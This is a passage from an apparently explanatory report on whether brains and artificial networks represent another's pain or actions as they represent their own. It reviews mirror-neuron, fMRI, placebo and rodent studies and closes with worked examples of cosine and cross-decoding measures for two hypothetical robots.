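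The cells did better together than individually. A probe trained on activity from all 177 cells, recorded while the monkey watched, identified the watched action perfectly when the object reached its final position. A probe trained on activity recorded while the monkey acted identified at most 50 to 60% of watched actions, compared with 33% for guessing. Some of the code is therefore shared, but a probe trained on the monkey's own actions misses most of the information about watched actions.

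Role may not be the only reason for the difference. The person sat facing the monkey, so when each moved the object to their own right, the monkey saw it go in opposite directions. The monkey also felt the object only when acting. Pomper and colleagues suggest that the cells represent the pursuit of a goal as seen from the observer's position. They leave open whether the goal is the actor's or the observer's own.

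Other recordings have found more overlap. In Jerjian, Sahani and Kraskov (2020), *Movement initiation and grasp representation in premotor and primary motor cortex*, the F5 population represented grasping similarly in acting and watching, but the primary motor cortex population did not. The most recent study, Chatzimichail, Paschalidis and colleagues (2026), *Dynamic population coding of kinematic structure across executed and observed actions*, may help explain the disagreement. They analysed 240 premotor mirror neurons during four kinds of grip, and classed 67 as congruent because their responses to the grips ranked similarly in acting and watching. Decoders trained on acting worked on watching, and vice versa, from the middle of the movement until the end of the hold, but their success depended entirely on the 67 congruent cells.

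They also compared the main directions along which the population's activity varied. Ten directions captured 67% of the variation when the monkeys watched but only 27% when they acted. The two sets of activity therefore overlap, but much of each is distinct.

Chatzimichail and colleagues next used *canonical correlation analysis*, which finds pairs of directions, one from acting and one from watching, along which activity rises and falls together. After alignment, cross-decoding worked for longer, and even the incongruent cells supported it weakly. *Progressively shifting patterns of co-modulation among premotor cortex neurons* (Zhao and Schieber, 2025) reports a similar result in three monkeys. The directions that separated four movements during acting were mostly distinct from those that separated them during watching, but canonical correlation analysis could partly align the two.

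Alignment of this kind is weaker evidence for role-invariance than ordinary cross-decoding. It shows that the relations among the grips are similar in the two conditions, but the experimenter supplies the transformation that maps one condition onto the other. The result is therefore compatible with two separate codes and a way of translating between them, which could also explain the apes' performance with the screens.

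The overlap between responses to acting and watching also depends on the brain area and the task. In *Hierarchical and Context-Dependent Encoding of Actions*, Bougou, Gamez and colleagues (2025) recorded from two people paralysed in all four limbs as they watched videos of hand actions or tried to make the same actions. Because the participants' hands didn't move, sensations from the hand could not explain differences between the conditions. In the superior parietal lobule, an area towards the top and back of the brain, 76 recorded units in one person and 61 in the other responded both to trying and to watching. The three electrode arrays in motor cortex recorded only 7, 18 and 16 such units. When one participant had to try one action while watching another, the parietal units carried information about the watched action only if it mattered for the task.

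Role-invariance in these areas is therefore a matter of degree, and it is more a property of populations than of single cells. It is less clear whether it amounts to a *representation* in this report's sense, because some other part of the brain would have to use the shared part of the activity. Pomper and colleagues looked for signs that cells with a shared code form a separate group, such as clustering in one place, and found no convincing evidence.

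### Do mirror neurons explain how we understand actions?

The Parma group proposed early on that they do. In *Premotor cortex and the recognition of motor actions* (1996), they argued that mirror neurons represent the observed action and that this motor representation is the basis for understanding it. They used "understanding" to mean only recognising that someone is performing an action, telling it apart from similar ones, and using this information to act appropriately. They reasoned that a monkey can predict what its own grasp will achieve because it has learned to associate the motor representation of grasping with the results. If seeing another's grasp produces the same motor representation, the monkey can use what it knows about its own actions to predict the other's.

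Some mirror neurons match observed and performed actions only broadly, and these seemed to respond to an action's goal rather than its details. Umiltà, Kohler and colleagues found in *I Know What You Are Doing* (2001) that some mirror neurons still fired when a screen hid the end of a grasp, so that the monkey had to infer it. Leonardo Fogassi and colleagues (2005) recorded 41 mirror neurons in the inferior parietal lobule while monkeys watched someone grasp food to eat it or an object to put it in a cup. Fifteen fired strongly only for grasping to eat and four only for grasping to place, before the eating or placing began.

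Some of these findings have more mundane explanations. People move slightly differently when they grasp an object for different purposes, so, as Chatzimichail and colleagues point out, cells sensitive to the movement could appear sensitive to the goal. They also cite later studies in which most mirror neurons did respond to movements without an object, though less strongly. De Schrijver, Decramer and Janssen (2024), in *Simple visual stimuli are sufficient to drive responses*, showed four macaques an abstract shape that moved towards an object without touching it. Most of the F5 cells that responded to both acting and watching also responded to the shape, so these cells, at least, do not seem to require a hand, a goal or a meaningful action.

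The neuroscientist Gregory Hickok attacked the theory more broadly in a 2009 paper and a later book, *The Myth of Mirror Neurons*. He objected that the brain has other ways to recognise actions. Gallese and colleagues themselves noted that cells in the superior temporal sulcus, a visual region, respond to the same hand actions as mirror neurons but have no motor activity. Hickok also objected that people can lose the ability to do something and still understand it. Some patients with brain damage can no longer use a tool properly but recognise when others do. People with Broca's aphasia, who speak with great difficulty, often understand spoken words well. Hickok concluded that the mirror-neuron theory of speech perception was "incorrect in any strong form", as Quanta Magazine's *Overexposure Distorted the Science of Mirror Neurons* (2024) reports.

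Such dissociations are strong evidence against the claim that understanding *requires* an intact motor system, but much weaker evidence against the claim that the motor system helps. Gallese and colleagues had noted that people with aphasia, including some with frontal damage, often have trouble recognising pantomimes. Both observations can be true if damage to motor areas makes recognition worse without abolishing it.

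Defenders of the theory have largely moved to this weaker position. Giacomo Rizzolatti, one of the discoverers, and the philosopher Corrado Sinigaglia accept that visual processing alone can identify an action. They hold that the mirror mechanism adds an "understanding from the inside" that vision cannot provide. This view is compatible with Hickok's dissociations, but it makes the theory harder to test. Pomper and colleagues say that researchers would have to define this understanding in measurable terms, interfere with F5 mirror neurons and check whether the understanding was impaired.

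The closest thing to such an experiment is a 2020 study, described by Pomper and colleagues, in which Taihei Ninomiya and others disabled the F5 neurons that project to the medial prefrontal cortex. The monkeys became worse at detecting when another monkey had made a wrong choice, so F5 seems to be useful for processing others' actions. But the experimenters selected these neurons by where they project, so the result doesn't show that mirroring was responsible.

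### Mirror neurons as a product of learning

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes, whose idea about self-experience inspired the bucket test for chimpanzees, asks how mirror neurons come to match seen actions to performed ones. Heyes (2009) argues that they acquire this property through ordinary associative learning, an account that *Mirror Neurons*, by Cook, Bird and colleagues, develops at length. On this account, when a young monkey sees its own hand grasp a raisin, its motor cells for grasping and its visual cells that respond to grasping hands are active together, which strengthens the connections between them. Later, the sight of anyone's grasping hand activates the visual cells, which activate the motor cells.

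People can't see their own faces this way, but a mirror, or a parent who copies a baby's smile, can provide the same pairing. Dancing in time with others can also provide it.

This account explains the otherwise puzzling finding that some cells respond to seeing one action and performing a different one. Animals often see one thing while doing another, so connections formed by experience should sometimes link different actions. A laboratory monkey, for example, regularly sees an experimenter put food down just before it picks the food up, and could come to associate the sight of placing with its own grasping. The account also makes role-invariance less remarkable. The monkey's visual cells respond to another's hand because it looks like the monkey's own, so the monkey doesn't have to discover that other agents are like itself.

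Catmur, Walsh and Heyes (2007) tested the account by trying to reverse the effect in people. Normally, watching an index finger move makes the muscle that moves one's own index finger easier to activate, which researchers can measure by applying a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex. The volunteers practised moving their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, and their index finger whenever they saw a little finger move. Afterwards, watching an index finger had more effect on the little-finger muscle. Presumably the volunteers could still tell which finger they were watching, so they can't have been relying on which muscle responded.

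Heyes says in BrainFacts' *What Scientists Learned Amid the Fluctuating Fad in Mirror Neurons Research* that "it's very easy to make mirror neurons" and just as easy to stop them from working like mirror neurons. The account doesn't depend on anything specific to brains, so one might expect similar units in artificial networks that learn from acting and watching.

Those who think natural selection produced the matching have pointed to newborns, who reportedly copy facial gestures before they could have learned what their own faces are doing. But nearly all of that evidence may come from a single gesture, sticking out the tongue, which babies may do for other reasons. A compromise is that genes guide the learning without replacing it, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Mirror Neurons* describes this question as still under debate. Even if the matching is learned, it could still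 have a function, just as reading is learned and useful.

Heyes and Caroline Catmur reviewed the field in *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?* (2022). They concluded that the human brain areas thought to contain mirror neurons contribute to low-level processing of observed actions, such as distinguishing types of grip, but not to inferring what the actor intends. They found strong evidence that these areas help people copy body movements. The motor system also helps listeners tell speech sounds apart in noise, although it was uncertain whether mirror neurons play a specific role. They also found that later research had confirmed the importance of associative learning in the origin of mirror neurons.

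Heyes is hardly neutral on that last question. But the conclusion about grips fits the newer monkey recordings well, since Chatzimichail and colleagues found that premotor activity closely followed the hand's changing position and speed. They are more hopeful than Heyes and Catmur that such information helps an observer work out intentions, because the way someone reaches for a bottle can indicate what they mean to do with it. Their experiment did not test whether the monkeys inferred intentions.

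### From grasping to empathy

Even if the strongest version of the theory were true, and the same cells represented an action in the same way whoever performed it, this would not amount to affective empathy. In the storeroom, when A sees B heaving at the shelf, A's cells for heaving become active and give A a motor representation that matches B's movement. But the same cells would respond if B were cheerfully rearranging the furniture, and their activity doesn't in itself put A in distress. The cells therefore don't meet even the first of de Vignemont and Singer's conditions, that A must be in an affective state.

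Mirroring also doesn't easily explain how A knows that the trouble is B's. The more completely a cell ignores who is acting, the less its activity can distinguish B's trouble from A's own. Other cells could provide that information, and the suppressed cells that Kraskov and Mukamel found might be among them, but then mirroring is only part of the explanation.

The original recordings gave little reason to expect a link with emotion. Gallese and colleagues also tested gestures with emotional meaning, which had no effect on the mirror neurons. Pier Francesco Ferrari and colleagues later found F5 cells that respond to facial gestures, and Mukamel's patients made and watched emotional expressions. These results are more relevant to emotion, since people often read feelings from faces. But a cell that responds to both making and seeing a smile may represent only the movement of the mouth, and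 people can smile without being happy.

Studies of empathy in people have to rely on indirect measures such as *mu suppression*, the weakening of a rhythm in the brain's electrical activity when people move or watch others move. In *The interpretation of mu suppression as an index of mirror neuron activity*, Hobson and Bishop (2017) found that mu suppression studies had largely failed to provide robust evidence that mirror neurons play a role in social processes. A meta-analysis by Soukayna Bekkali, Peter Enticott and colleagues found at most a modest and inconsistent relationship between emotional empathy and activity in supposed mirror areas, and no relationship between that activity and the tendency to mimic others. *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?* reports that behavioural and neurological studies also failed to support the "broken mirror" theory, which attributed the social difficulties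 of autistic people to faulty mirror neurons.

Even a reliable correlation would not show which factor influences the other. People who care more about others may watch them more closely, and closer attention could by itself increase the motor response. Evidence for affective empathy would have to come from cells or brain areas that respond to an affective state, such as pain, both in oneself and in someone else.

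## Does the brain represent another's pain as it represents its own?

Pain is a convenient test case for affective empathy because an experimenter can deliver a controlled amount of it to either a volunteer or someone the volunteer is watching. Most human studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. Early results suggested that the brain reuses its own pain system for other people's pain. Studies with stricter methods have since suggested that the overlap is smaller and less specific to pain than it first appeared.

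### The same areas

Tania Singer and colleagues' *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain* (2004) reports the best-known experiment. According to Innovations Report's *Feeling empathy for a loved-one*, the team recruited 16 couples because they expected partners to empathise with each other. They scanned the woman in each couple while electrodes delivered pulses to her or to her partner, who was in the same room. HealthDay's *Empathy not just an idea* reports that an arrow indicating whether the pulse was painful was enough to produce a response, without her seeing him wince.

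Two areas of the cortex became active both when the woman was in pain and when her partner was. They were the *anterior insula*, the front of a fold deep in each side of the brain, and part of the *anterior cingulate cortex*, on the brain's inner surface. Activity in both areas correlated with the women's empathy scores. The areas that process the sensory side of pain, such as where it is, responded only to the woman's own pain. Singer and colleagues concluded that empathy for pain involves how bad pain feels but not its sensory qualities. For years most neuroscientists accepted some version of this view, according to *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary*.

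But two states can activate the same area without being encoded in the same way. An fMRI scan divides the brain into small blocks called *voxels*, each containing many thousands of neurons, and records one number for each block. For example, the activity of Robot A's two-unit layer was (4, 2) when A was stuck and (2, 4) when B was stuck. A scanner that recorded only the sum would show 6 in both cases and 2 when nobody was stuck, so the layer would seem to respond identically to A's trouble and B's. Similarly, one group of neurons in a brain might respond only to one's own pain and another only to other people's. If both groups were in the same voxels, the scan would show overlap.

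### The same patterns?

The pattern of activity across many voxels can reveal more than their average activity. *Felt and Seen Pain Evoke the Same Local Patterns of Cortical Activity* (Corradi Dell’Acqua, Hofstetter and Vuilleumier, 2011) compared these patterns in 28 women when they felt pain in one hand and when they saw another person's hand in pain. In the whole-brain analysis, only the anterior insula had similar patterns in the two conditions. More targeted analyses also found similar patterns in the right middle insula and the middle part of the cingulate cortex.

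In the anterior insula, however, the pattern for the women's own pain also resembled the pattern for unpleasant pictures that involved no pain. *Fine-grained analysis of shared neural circuits between perceived and observed pain* (2012), a commentary on the experiment, therefore distinguishes the anterior insula from the middle insula and middle cingulate, where the shared information seemed specific to pain.

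Five years later, Corradi-Dell'Acqua, Tusche and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-modal representations of first-hand and vicarious pain, disgust and fairness*, tested directly whether the shared pattern was specific to pain. Nineteen women received painful electric shocks and disgusting tastes, matched for unpleasantness, and watched a friend receive the same. They also played a game in which strangers made unfair offers of money to them or to the friend. For each kind of event, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the unpleasant version from a neutral one, then tested it on a different kind of event, a different person or both.

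The measure of classifier performance was *d′*, which is 0 for guessing. In the left anterior insula and the middle cingulate, classifiers trained on a woman's responses to her own pain also worked on her responses to her friend's pain, and vice versa, with *d′* of at least 0.21. This effect is small, since even a *d′* of 0.3 corresponds to only about 56% correct for an unbiased classifier, against 50% for guessing.

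Classifiers transferred no worse when the kind of event changed as well as the person. d′ was at least 0.30 in both areas for transfer between a woman's own pain and her friend's disgust. Classifiers also transferred between her own pain and unfair offers. The shared pattern therefore can't be specific to pain, and may represent something like unpleasantness.

By contrast, classifiers trained on activity in the right anterior insula could detect pain, disgust and unfairness separately, but mostly failed when the experimenters switched the person or the kind of event.

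Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016), in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, proposed a stricter test, under which a brain pattern represents pain only if it tracks how much something hurts, does not respond to other unpleasant experiences, and works for several types of pain. They applied heat of 46, 47 or 48°C to the forearms and feet of 28 people, and showed them photographs of injuries to other people's hands and feet. The participants imagined each injury happening to their own body and rated its intensity.

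Krishnan and colleagues used a whole-brain pattern from earlier research for felt pain. For observed pain, they trained a new pattern, each time testing it on a person whose data they had left out of the training. The table shows how often each pattern responded more strongly to high pain than to low pain. Chance is 50%, and neither cross-decoding result (32% and 64%) differed significantly from it.

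| Pattern | Felt pain | Observed pain |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on felt pain | 100% | 32% |
| Trained on observed pain | 64% | 100% |

The felt-pain pattern relied on the insula and cingulate, among other areas, while the observed-pain pattern relied mainly on areas that are active when people think about what others think and want. Both kinds of pain activated parts of the anterior insula and cingulate, as in Singer's experiment, but even in those parts, patterns trained on one kind could not predict the intensity of the other. In a smaller experiment with 15 people, who watched without imagining themselves in the other's place, the felt-pain pattern again responded more to real shocks and the observed-pain pattern more to pictures.

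These results conflict less than they seem to. Corradi-Dell'Acqua's classifiers were tested on distinguishing unpleasant events from neutral ones, while Krishnan's patterns were tested on distinguishing more pain from less, which makes a weak shared signal harder to detect. The women in the first experiment also knew that a friend nearby was receiving the same shock as they had. In the second, participants felt heat on their own skin and viewed photographs of strangers' injuries, so the two conditions differed in much more than who was in pain.

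Some of the failed transfers are also weak evidence against shared patterns. In the cingulate, a pattern trained on observed pain did not reliably predict even observed pain (57%), so there was no reason to expect it to predict felt pain. The failure in the anterior insula is more informative, because the pattern trained there predicted observed pain better (71%). Krishnan and colleagues accept that weak shared patterns may exist and that their method was not the most sensitive way to find them, but they deny that such patterns are enough to represent someone else's pain.

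### Pain, unpleasantness or salience

The anterior insula and cingulate respond to many things besides pain. Krishnan and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 3,500 imaging studies in which these areas were among the most frequently active, whatever the task. Pain-related parts of the cingulate can even be active in people born unable to feel pain. Many researchers suspect these areas respond to *salience*, an event's tendency to grab attention.

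*Nociceptive Local Field Potentials Recorded from the Human Insula Are Not Specific* (Liberati, Klöcker and colleagues, 2016) provides some of the most direct evidence that the insula's responses to painful stimuli are not specific to pain. Electrodes recorded activity at 47 sites in the human insula while people received brief painful stimuli, vibrations, sounds and flashes. All four produced consistent responses, with matching distributions across the insula.

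Salience is a problem for cross-decoding. When the shelf falls in the storeroom, A will become alert whether it lands on A or on B. A probe for alertness would therefore transfer from A's accidents to B's, but it would also respond if A won the lottery. A shared code for unpleasantness would be more interesting because it would satisfy de Vignemont and Singer's second condition for empathy, that the two states have the same character, provided that a shared valence is enough. Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish salience from unpleasantness, because it included no exciting but pleasant events.

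The salience objection is much weaker against Krishnan's patterns. If both patterns measured salience, a painful burn and a shocking photograph should each have activated both, and they did not. This experiment rules out salience best, but the same result also counts against a shared code.

Recordings from inside the skull may eventually help answer this question. *Intracranial human recordings reveal association between neural activity and perceived intensity* describes seven epilepsy patients who watched clips of a woman in pain. Activity in the insula varied with how much pain they thought she was in from clip to clip. Some sites tracked only her facial expressions, some only the sight of a belt hitting her hand, and some both. This is more specific than a general response to important events, although greater pain is also more salient. To test for a shared code, researchers would have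 to record from the same sites while the patients were in pain themselves.

### Reducing one's own pain

All the evidence so far is correlational. If the brain uses its own pain system to respond to the pain of others, reducing someone's own pain should also reduce their empathy for pain. Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation* by giving 49 of 102 participants an inactive treatment that they presented as a strong painkiller. All participants then received electric shocks and watched another person receive them.

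The placebo group rated their own pain lower than the control group did (d = 0.79). They also rated the other person's pain lower (d = 0.52) and found it less unpleasant to watch (d = 0.44), even though the experimenters had told them that the other person's pain was unchanged. The placebo group also had less activity in the anterior insula and middle cingulate, by similar amounts for felt pain (d = 0.46) and observed pain (d = 0.40).

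In a second experiment, 50 people received the placebo treatment, and half of them also took naltrexone, which blocks the receptors for opioids, including the painkillers that the body makes itself. The naltrexone group gave higher ratings on all three questions (effects between 0.62 and 0.70), so blocking the relief of their own pain also restored their empathy.

These experiments show that people's own pain is connected to their response to another's, but the two need not share a code. People who have just found the shocks mild may infer that the other person does too, whatever the experimenter says. That would be cognitive empathy based on one's own experience, like the apes' use of what they had learned about the screens. Alternatively, the body's opioids might dampen two separate codes. A placebo might also dull unpleasant feelings in general. *Beyond Sharing Unpleasant Affect* (Rütgen,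 Wirth and colleagues, 2021) found that the treatment also affected people's experience of unpleasant touch, but argues that the opioid effect on empathy is specific to pain.

People in these experiments don't seem to share the sensory side of another's pain. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021) used realistic pictures to look for a reduction in empathy specific to the bodily senses, and did not find one. This agrees with Singer's original conclusion.

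In the newest experiment in this series, *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) gave 35 people naltrexone in one session and a placebo in another. To remove the influence of expectations about painkillers, they told participants that both were contrast agents for the scanner. Naltrexone blocks the body's own pain relief, so the researchers predicted more pain and more empathy. Instead, participants on naltrexone rated their own shocks as less painful (d = 0.43) and the other person's as less unpleasant to watch (d = 0.36). Their estimates of how much pain the other person was in did not change significantly.

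The two feelings changed together, though in the opposite direction to the one expected, which mildly supports a link between them. But the effects were small, naltrexone did not change how long people could keep a hand in cold water, and a technical fault left the team without usable brain data. Braunstein and colleagues also point out that all the placebo experiments come from their own laboratory and have not yet been replicated elsewhere, though others have reported similar effects with the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol).

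### Cells and circuits in rodents

Only recordings from single cells can show whether the same neurons respond to felt and observed pain. In *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (2019), Carrillo, Han and colleagues implanted electrodes in 17 rats. Each rat watched another receive foot shocks. At other times, the observer felt a painfully hot laser on its own paws or tail, or heard a tone it had learned to associate with shocks. The tone was included to separate responses to pain from responses to fear.

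The team followed 84 cells through all three conditions, and 59 responded to the other rat's shocks. Of these 59, 25 also responded to the rat's own pain but not to the tone, 11 to the tone but not to pain, and only three to both. If the cells had simply registered salience, more should have responded to all three. However, the tone produced weaker activity overall, and the experimenters played it a day after the other conditions, by which time some cells could have drifted away from the electrodes. Carrillo and colleagues accept that they haven't shown that the cells are specific to pain, which would require testing many other emotions.

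They also tested cross-decoding with 69 cells. A decoder trained while the rats watched another rat receive shocks could estimate the intensity of the laser on their own bodies (the correlation between actual and decoded values was 0.66), but one trained on the laser could not estimate the intensity of the other rat's shocks (0.13). Many of the cells with the clearest information about a rat's own pain evidently carry little information about another's. Decoding worked in both directions for the 11 cells that responded significantly to both, but this was likely because those cells were selected for responding to both.

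The cingulate also affects what rats do. Rats usually freeze when they see another rat receive shocks. Carrillo and colleagues injected six rats with a drug that silenced the area. These rats froze much less than eight control rats while watching, but just as much when they heard the tone. The drug silenced every kind of cell in the area, so the experiment doesn't show that the mirror cells in particular were responsible.

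Rats respond strongly in this way only if they have received shocks themselves. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that a rat in pain hears its own squeaks, and that this connects its pain cells to the sound, so that another rat's squeak can later activate them. Heyes explains motor mirror neurons in much the same way, with the sight of a hand in place of the squeaks.

Smith, Asada and Malenka (2021), in *Anterior cingulate inputs to nucleus accumbens control the social transfer of pain*, studied how pain spreads between mice. As Sukel (2021) describes in *I Feel Your Pain*, the researchers injected an irritant into one hind paw of a mouse and left it with a cagemate for an hour. The uninjured cagemate became more sensitive to touch in both hind paws for about four hours. Pain relief also spread between mice, as those with inflamed paws became less sensitive after spending time with an inflamed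 mouse that had received morphine.

Smith and colleagues then used light to switch off connections from the anterior cingulate to the *nucleus accumbens*, an area important for motivation. This reduced the pain that the bystander caught from the injured mouse, but not the injured mouse's own pain. Activating the connections made the bystander's sensitivity to pain last for days. Switching them off did not stop mice from catching fear from each other, which required connections from the cingulate to the amygdala instead. The bystander may end up in a state like the injured mouse's, but through connections that the injured mouse's own pain does not require.

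In this report's terms, both sets of experiments concern emotional contagion. *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents* argues that the animals catch an emotional state rather than just copy behaviour, since rats that watch others jump from a shock don't jump themselves. But a mouse with sore paws gives no sign of knowing that the soreness began with its cagemate. Carrillo and colleagues make the same point about their rats.

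### Sharing by habit and sharing on request

The brain seems to represent another's pain partly as it represents its own. In people, the shared part looks more like unpleasantness than pain, and it is small compared with the information that differs between the two cases. The evidence for sharing specific to pain is stronger in rats, where it comes from a minority of cells that fMRI could not pick out. The placebo experiments make it likely that the shared part affects how people feel about another's pain, but they don't show what that part encodes.

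How much a person's brain shares another's experience can also depend on what that person is trying to do. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned 18 offenders with psychopathy, a personality disorder that involves callousness and a lack of remorse, and 26 other people. The participants watched short clips of one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. According to Therapy Toronto's *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy*, the researchers first asked them to watch as they would a favourite film. They later asked them to feel with the people in the clips. Finally, the participants experienced similar touches themselves, so the researchers could identify the brain areas each person used for first-hand experience.

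During the first viewing, the offenders activated these areas less than the other group did. When the researchers told everyone to feel with the actors, the difference shrank markedly. The offenders apparently could respond this way but usually didn't. *Rational, emotional, or both* describes a similar difference in behaviour. People with psychopathic traits do about as well as others on tasks that tell them to take someone's perspective, but considerably worse on tasks that don't.

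Meffert's scans provide indirect evidence. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls the interpretation somewhat speculative because it rests entirely on brain activity. Activity in the same areas is also ambiguous in all the ways that Singer's overlap is. The instruction may also have made the offenders watch the hands more closely, and an instruction does not always remove the difference. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking* (2013), people who scored higher on the interpersonal and emotional traits of psychopathy had weaker responses in the amygdala and insula even while imagining how another person felt.

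Still, a researcher who had scanned Meffert's offenders only during the first viewing might have concluded that they couldn't share what others feel, but might have noticed little unusual after scanning them only during the second. Researchers measuring shared representation need to specify what the subject was doing at the time, and a low score on one occasion doesn't show that the capacity is missing.

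## When would a representation shared between self and other amount to empathy?

Brain scans show that responses to one's own pain and to another's partly overlap, but "overlap" can mean several things. In an artificial network, an experimenter can record every unit and measure exactly what is shared and how much. It is harder to decide how much sharing, and of what kind, would amount to empathy.

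### The angle between two kinds of distress

Suppose robot A works under the shelf on some days and robot B on others, and the shelf sometimes falls. There are then four kinds of episode, depending on which robot is under the shelf and whether that robot is in distress. An experimenter records the activity of a two-unit layer in A's network and averages it over many episodes of each kind.

| Who is under the shelf | Shelf holds | Shelf falls | Change |
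|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (5, 2) | d_self = (4, 1) |
| B | (1, 5) | (5, 4) | d_other = (4, −1) |

Here d_self is the change that distress makes to A's average activity when the distress is A's own, and d_other is the change when it is B's. One measure of role-invariance is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (d_self · d_other) / (|d_self| |d_other|) = (16 − 1) / (√17 × √17) = 15/17 ≈ 0.88

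A cosine of 1 means that distress moves the activity in the same direction whoever has it, 0 means the two directions are at right angles (*orthogonal*), and −1 means they are opposite. The angle here is about 28 degrees.

The two changes have a shared part, their average, which is (4, 0). What remains is (0, 1) for A's distress and (0, −1) for B's. If d_self and d_other are equally long, the cosine depends only on the length of the shared part, s, and the length of the remainder, r:

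cos θ = (s² − r²) / (s² + r²) = (16 − 1) / (16 + 1)

*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) uses an equivalent formula for networks that learn the shapes and colours of objects. The paper calls the remainder "noise" because the difference between a square and a circle shouldn't depend on colour. With distress, however, the remainder helps show whose distress it is, which A needs to know.

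The other common measure is cross-decoding accuracy. A probe trained on A's own accidents might compute "4 × unit 1 + unit 2" and classify anything above 13.5 as distress. Its output is 9 when the shelf holds over B and 24 when it falls on B, so it is right both times. But suppose unit 2 were 10 higher whenever B was under the shelf. The outputs would then be 19 and 34, and the probe would classify every episode involving B as distress, though the cosine would still be 0.88. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting the average activity for the new condition before testing the probe. Experimenters who skip this step may get a very different result from the same network.

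Random variation matters too. If activity varies along the probe's direction with standard deviation σ, Yang and colleagues' approximation gives

accuracy ≈ Φ(|d_other| cos θ / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1, the probe trained on A's accidents is right about 97% of the time on B's, and one trained on B's accidents is right 98% of the time. With σ = 2, cross-decoding accuracy falls to 82%. A network with a cosine of only 0.3 but σ = 0.5 would reach 89%, so good cross-decoding does not show that two codes are nearly the same. The cosine isn't sufficient either. John (2026), in *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations*, describes a theory in which four geometric properties jointly determine how well learning transfers.

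Neuroscientists already use both measures. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys during a task that switched without warning between two contexts with different rules. Just after an image appeared, an ordinary probe could read the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy. A probe tested on kinds of trial it had not trained on did no better than chance, so the region encoded the context, but not in a format shared across kinds of trial.

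The format also seems to matter for behaviour. Before the image appeared, cross-decoding of the context was worse on trials the monkeys then got wrong than on trials they got right, while ordinary decoding did not differ significantly between the two. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) applies the same two measures to language models.

### Separate codes with the same layout

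Two codes can have something in common even when their cosine is low. Suppose that A has a four-unit layer in which units 1 and 2 encode its own emotions and units 3 and 4 encode B's. The table gives the change from calm that each emotion produces.

| Emotion | When A has it | When B has it |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | (3, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 3, 1) |
| Fear | (3, −1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 3, −1) |
| Relief | (−3, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −3, 1) |

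The cosine between A's pain and B's pain is 0, and a probe for A's pain does not respond to anything that happens to B. But the cosines among the emotions are the same for A as for B: 0.8 between pain and fear, −0.8 between pain and relief, and −1 between fear and relief. Swapping units 1 and 2 with units 3 and 4 turns the code for A's emotions into the code for B's.

The human hippocampus does something similar with positions rather than emotions. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, recorded 726 neurons in 21 epilepsy patients who used a joystick to chase prey around a screen. The ten main directions of activity for the player's own position captured 70.7% of the variation in the neural maps of that position, but only 12.4% in the maps of the position of the prey the player went on to catch.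 Even so, a linear transformation could partly predict the prey's map from the player's own.

A classifier trained to tell from brain activity whether the player was on the left or the right was then applied to the position of the prey. It was correct 73% of the time for prey that the player caught, but only 32% of the time for prey that the player ignored. The second figure is well below chance, so the code for left and right was partly reversed. Both kinds of prey were equally "other", so how the brain related another's position to the player's own evidently depended on what the player was doing about the prey.

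De Vignemont and Singer required A's state to be "isomorphic" to B's. A's two sets of emotion units are isomorphic in the mathematical sense, but if only units 1 and 2 affect how A feels or what it avoids, A represents B's emotions in detail without sharing any of them. Orthogonal codes with the same layout are good evidence that an agent understands others in the terms it uses for itself, which is cognitive empathy at most. Anthropic's language model Claude, for example, appears to have nearly orthogonal directions for the emotions of different speakers.

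### Too much sharing and too little

Affective empathy must lie somewhere between two extremes. At one extreme, A's activity is exactly the same whether the shelf lands on A or on B. Without role-binding, A may tug at its own leg while B lies pinned, or become distressed without knowing why. This is confusion or, at best, emotional contagion. At the other extreme, A's representation of B's distress has nothing in common with A's own distress, and A stores it much as it stores the fact that a lamp has gone out. A may know precisely how B is doing, and may even rescue B, but it only knows about B's distress and does not share it.

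An agent with a cosine of 1 can still empathise if it deals with one agent at a time and records whose distress it is somewhere else. But suppose that both robots are under the shelf, and that A represents the scene by adding together the changes for each of them. If d_self and d_other are both (4, 0), the total is (4, 0) whichever robot is hurt. If they are (4, 1) and (4, −1), the totals differ, and A can tell which end of the shelf to lift. A network could instead keep separate records for the two agents. If it doesn't, empathy depends on some of the difference that lowers the cosine, and researchers who train a model to make its activity for self and other more alike risk removing that difference.

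Even the right mixture of shared content and role-binding isn't enough for empathy. Suppose another part of A's network estimates how good or bad things are, and A chooses actions to keep this estimate high. The estimate is a weighted sum of the changes in the two units, with calm worth 0. A's own distress is equally bad under all three sets of weights below.

| Weights on units 1 and 2 | Value of A's distress | Value of B's distress |
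|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | −4 | −4 |
| (−0.5, −2) | −4 | 0 |
| (0, −4) | −4 | +4 |

With the top set of weights, B's distress is as bad for A as its own. With the middle set A is indifferent to it, and with the bottom set A enjoys it. The representation is the same in all three cases, with a cosine of 0.88. Affective empathy therefore also requires that the shared content affect the agent's own valuation, so that B's distress is bad for A in something like the way A's own is. De Vignemont and Jacob would add that the shared state itself must make A aware that it comes from B.

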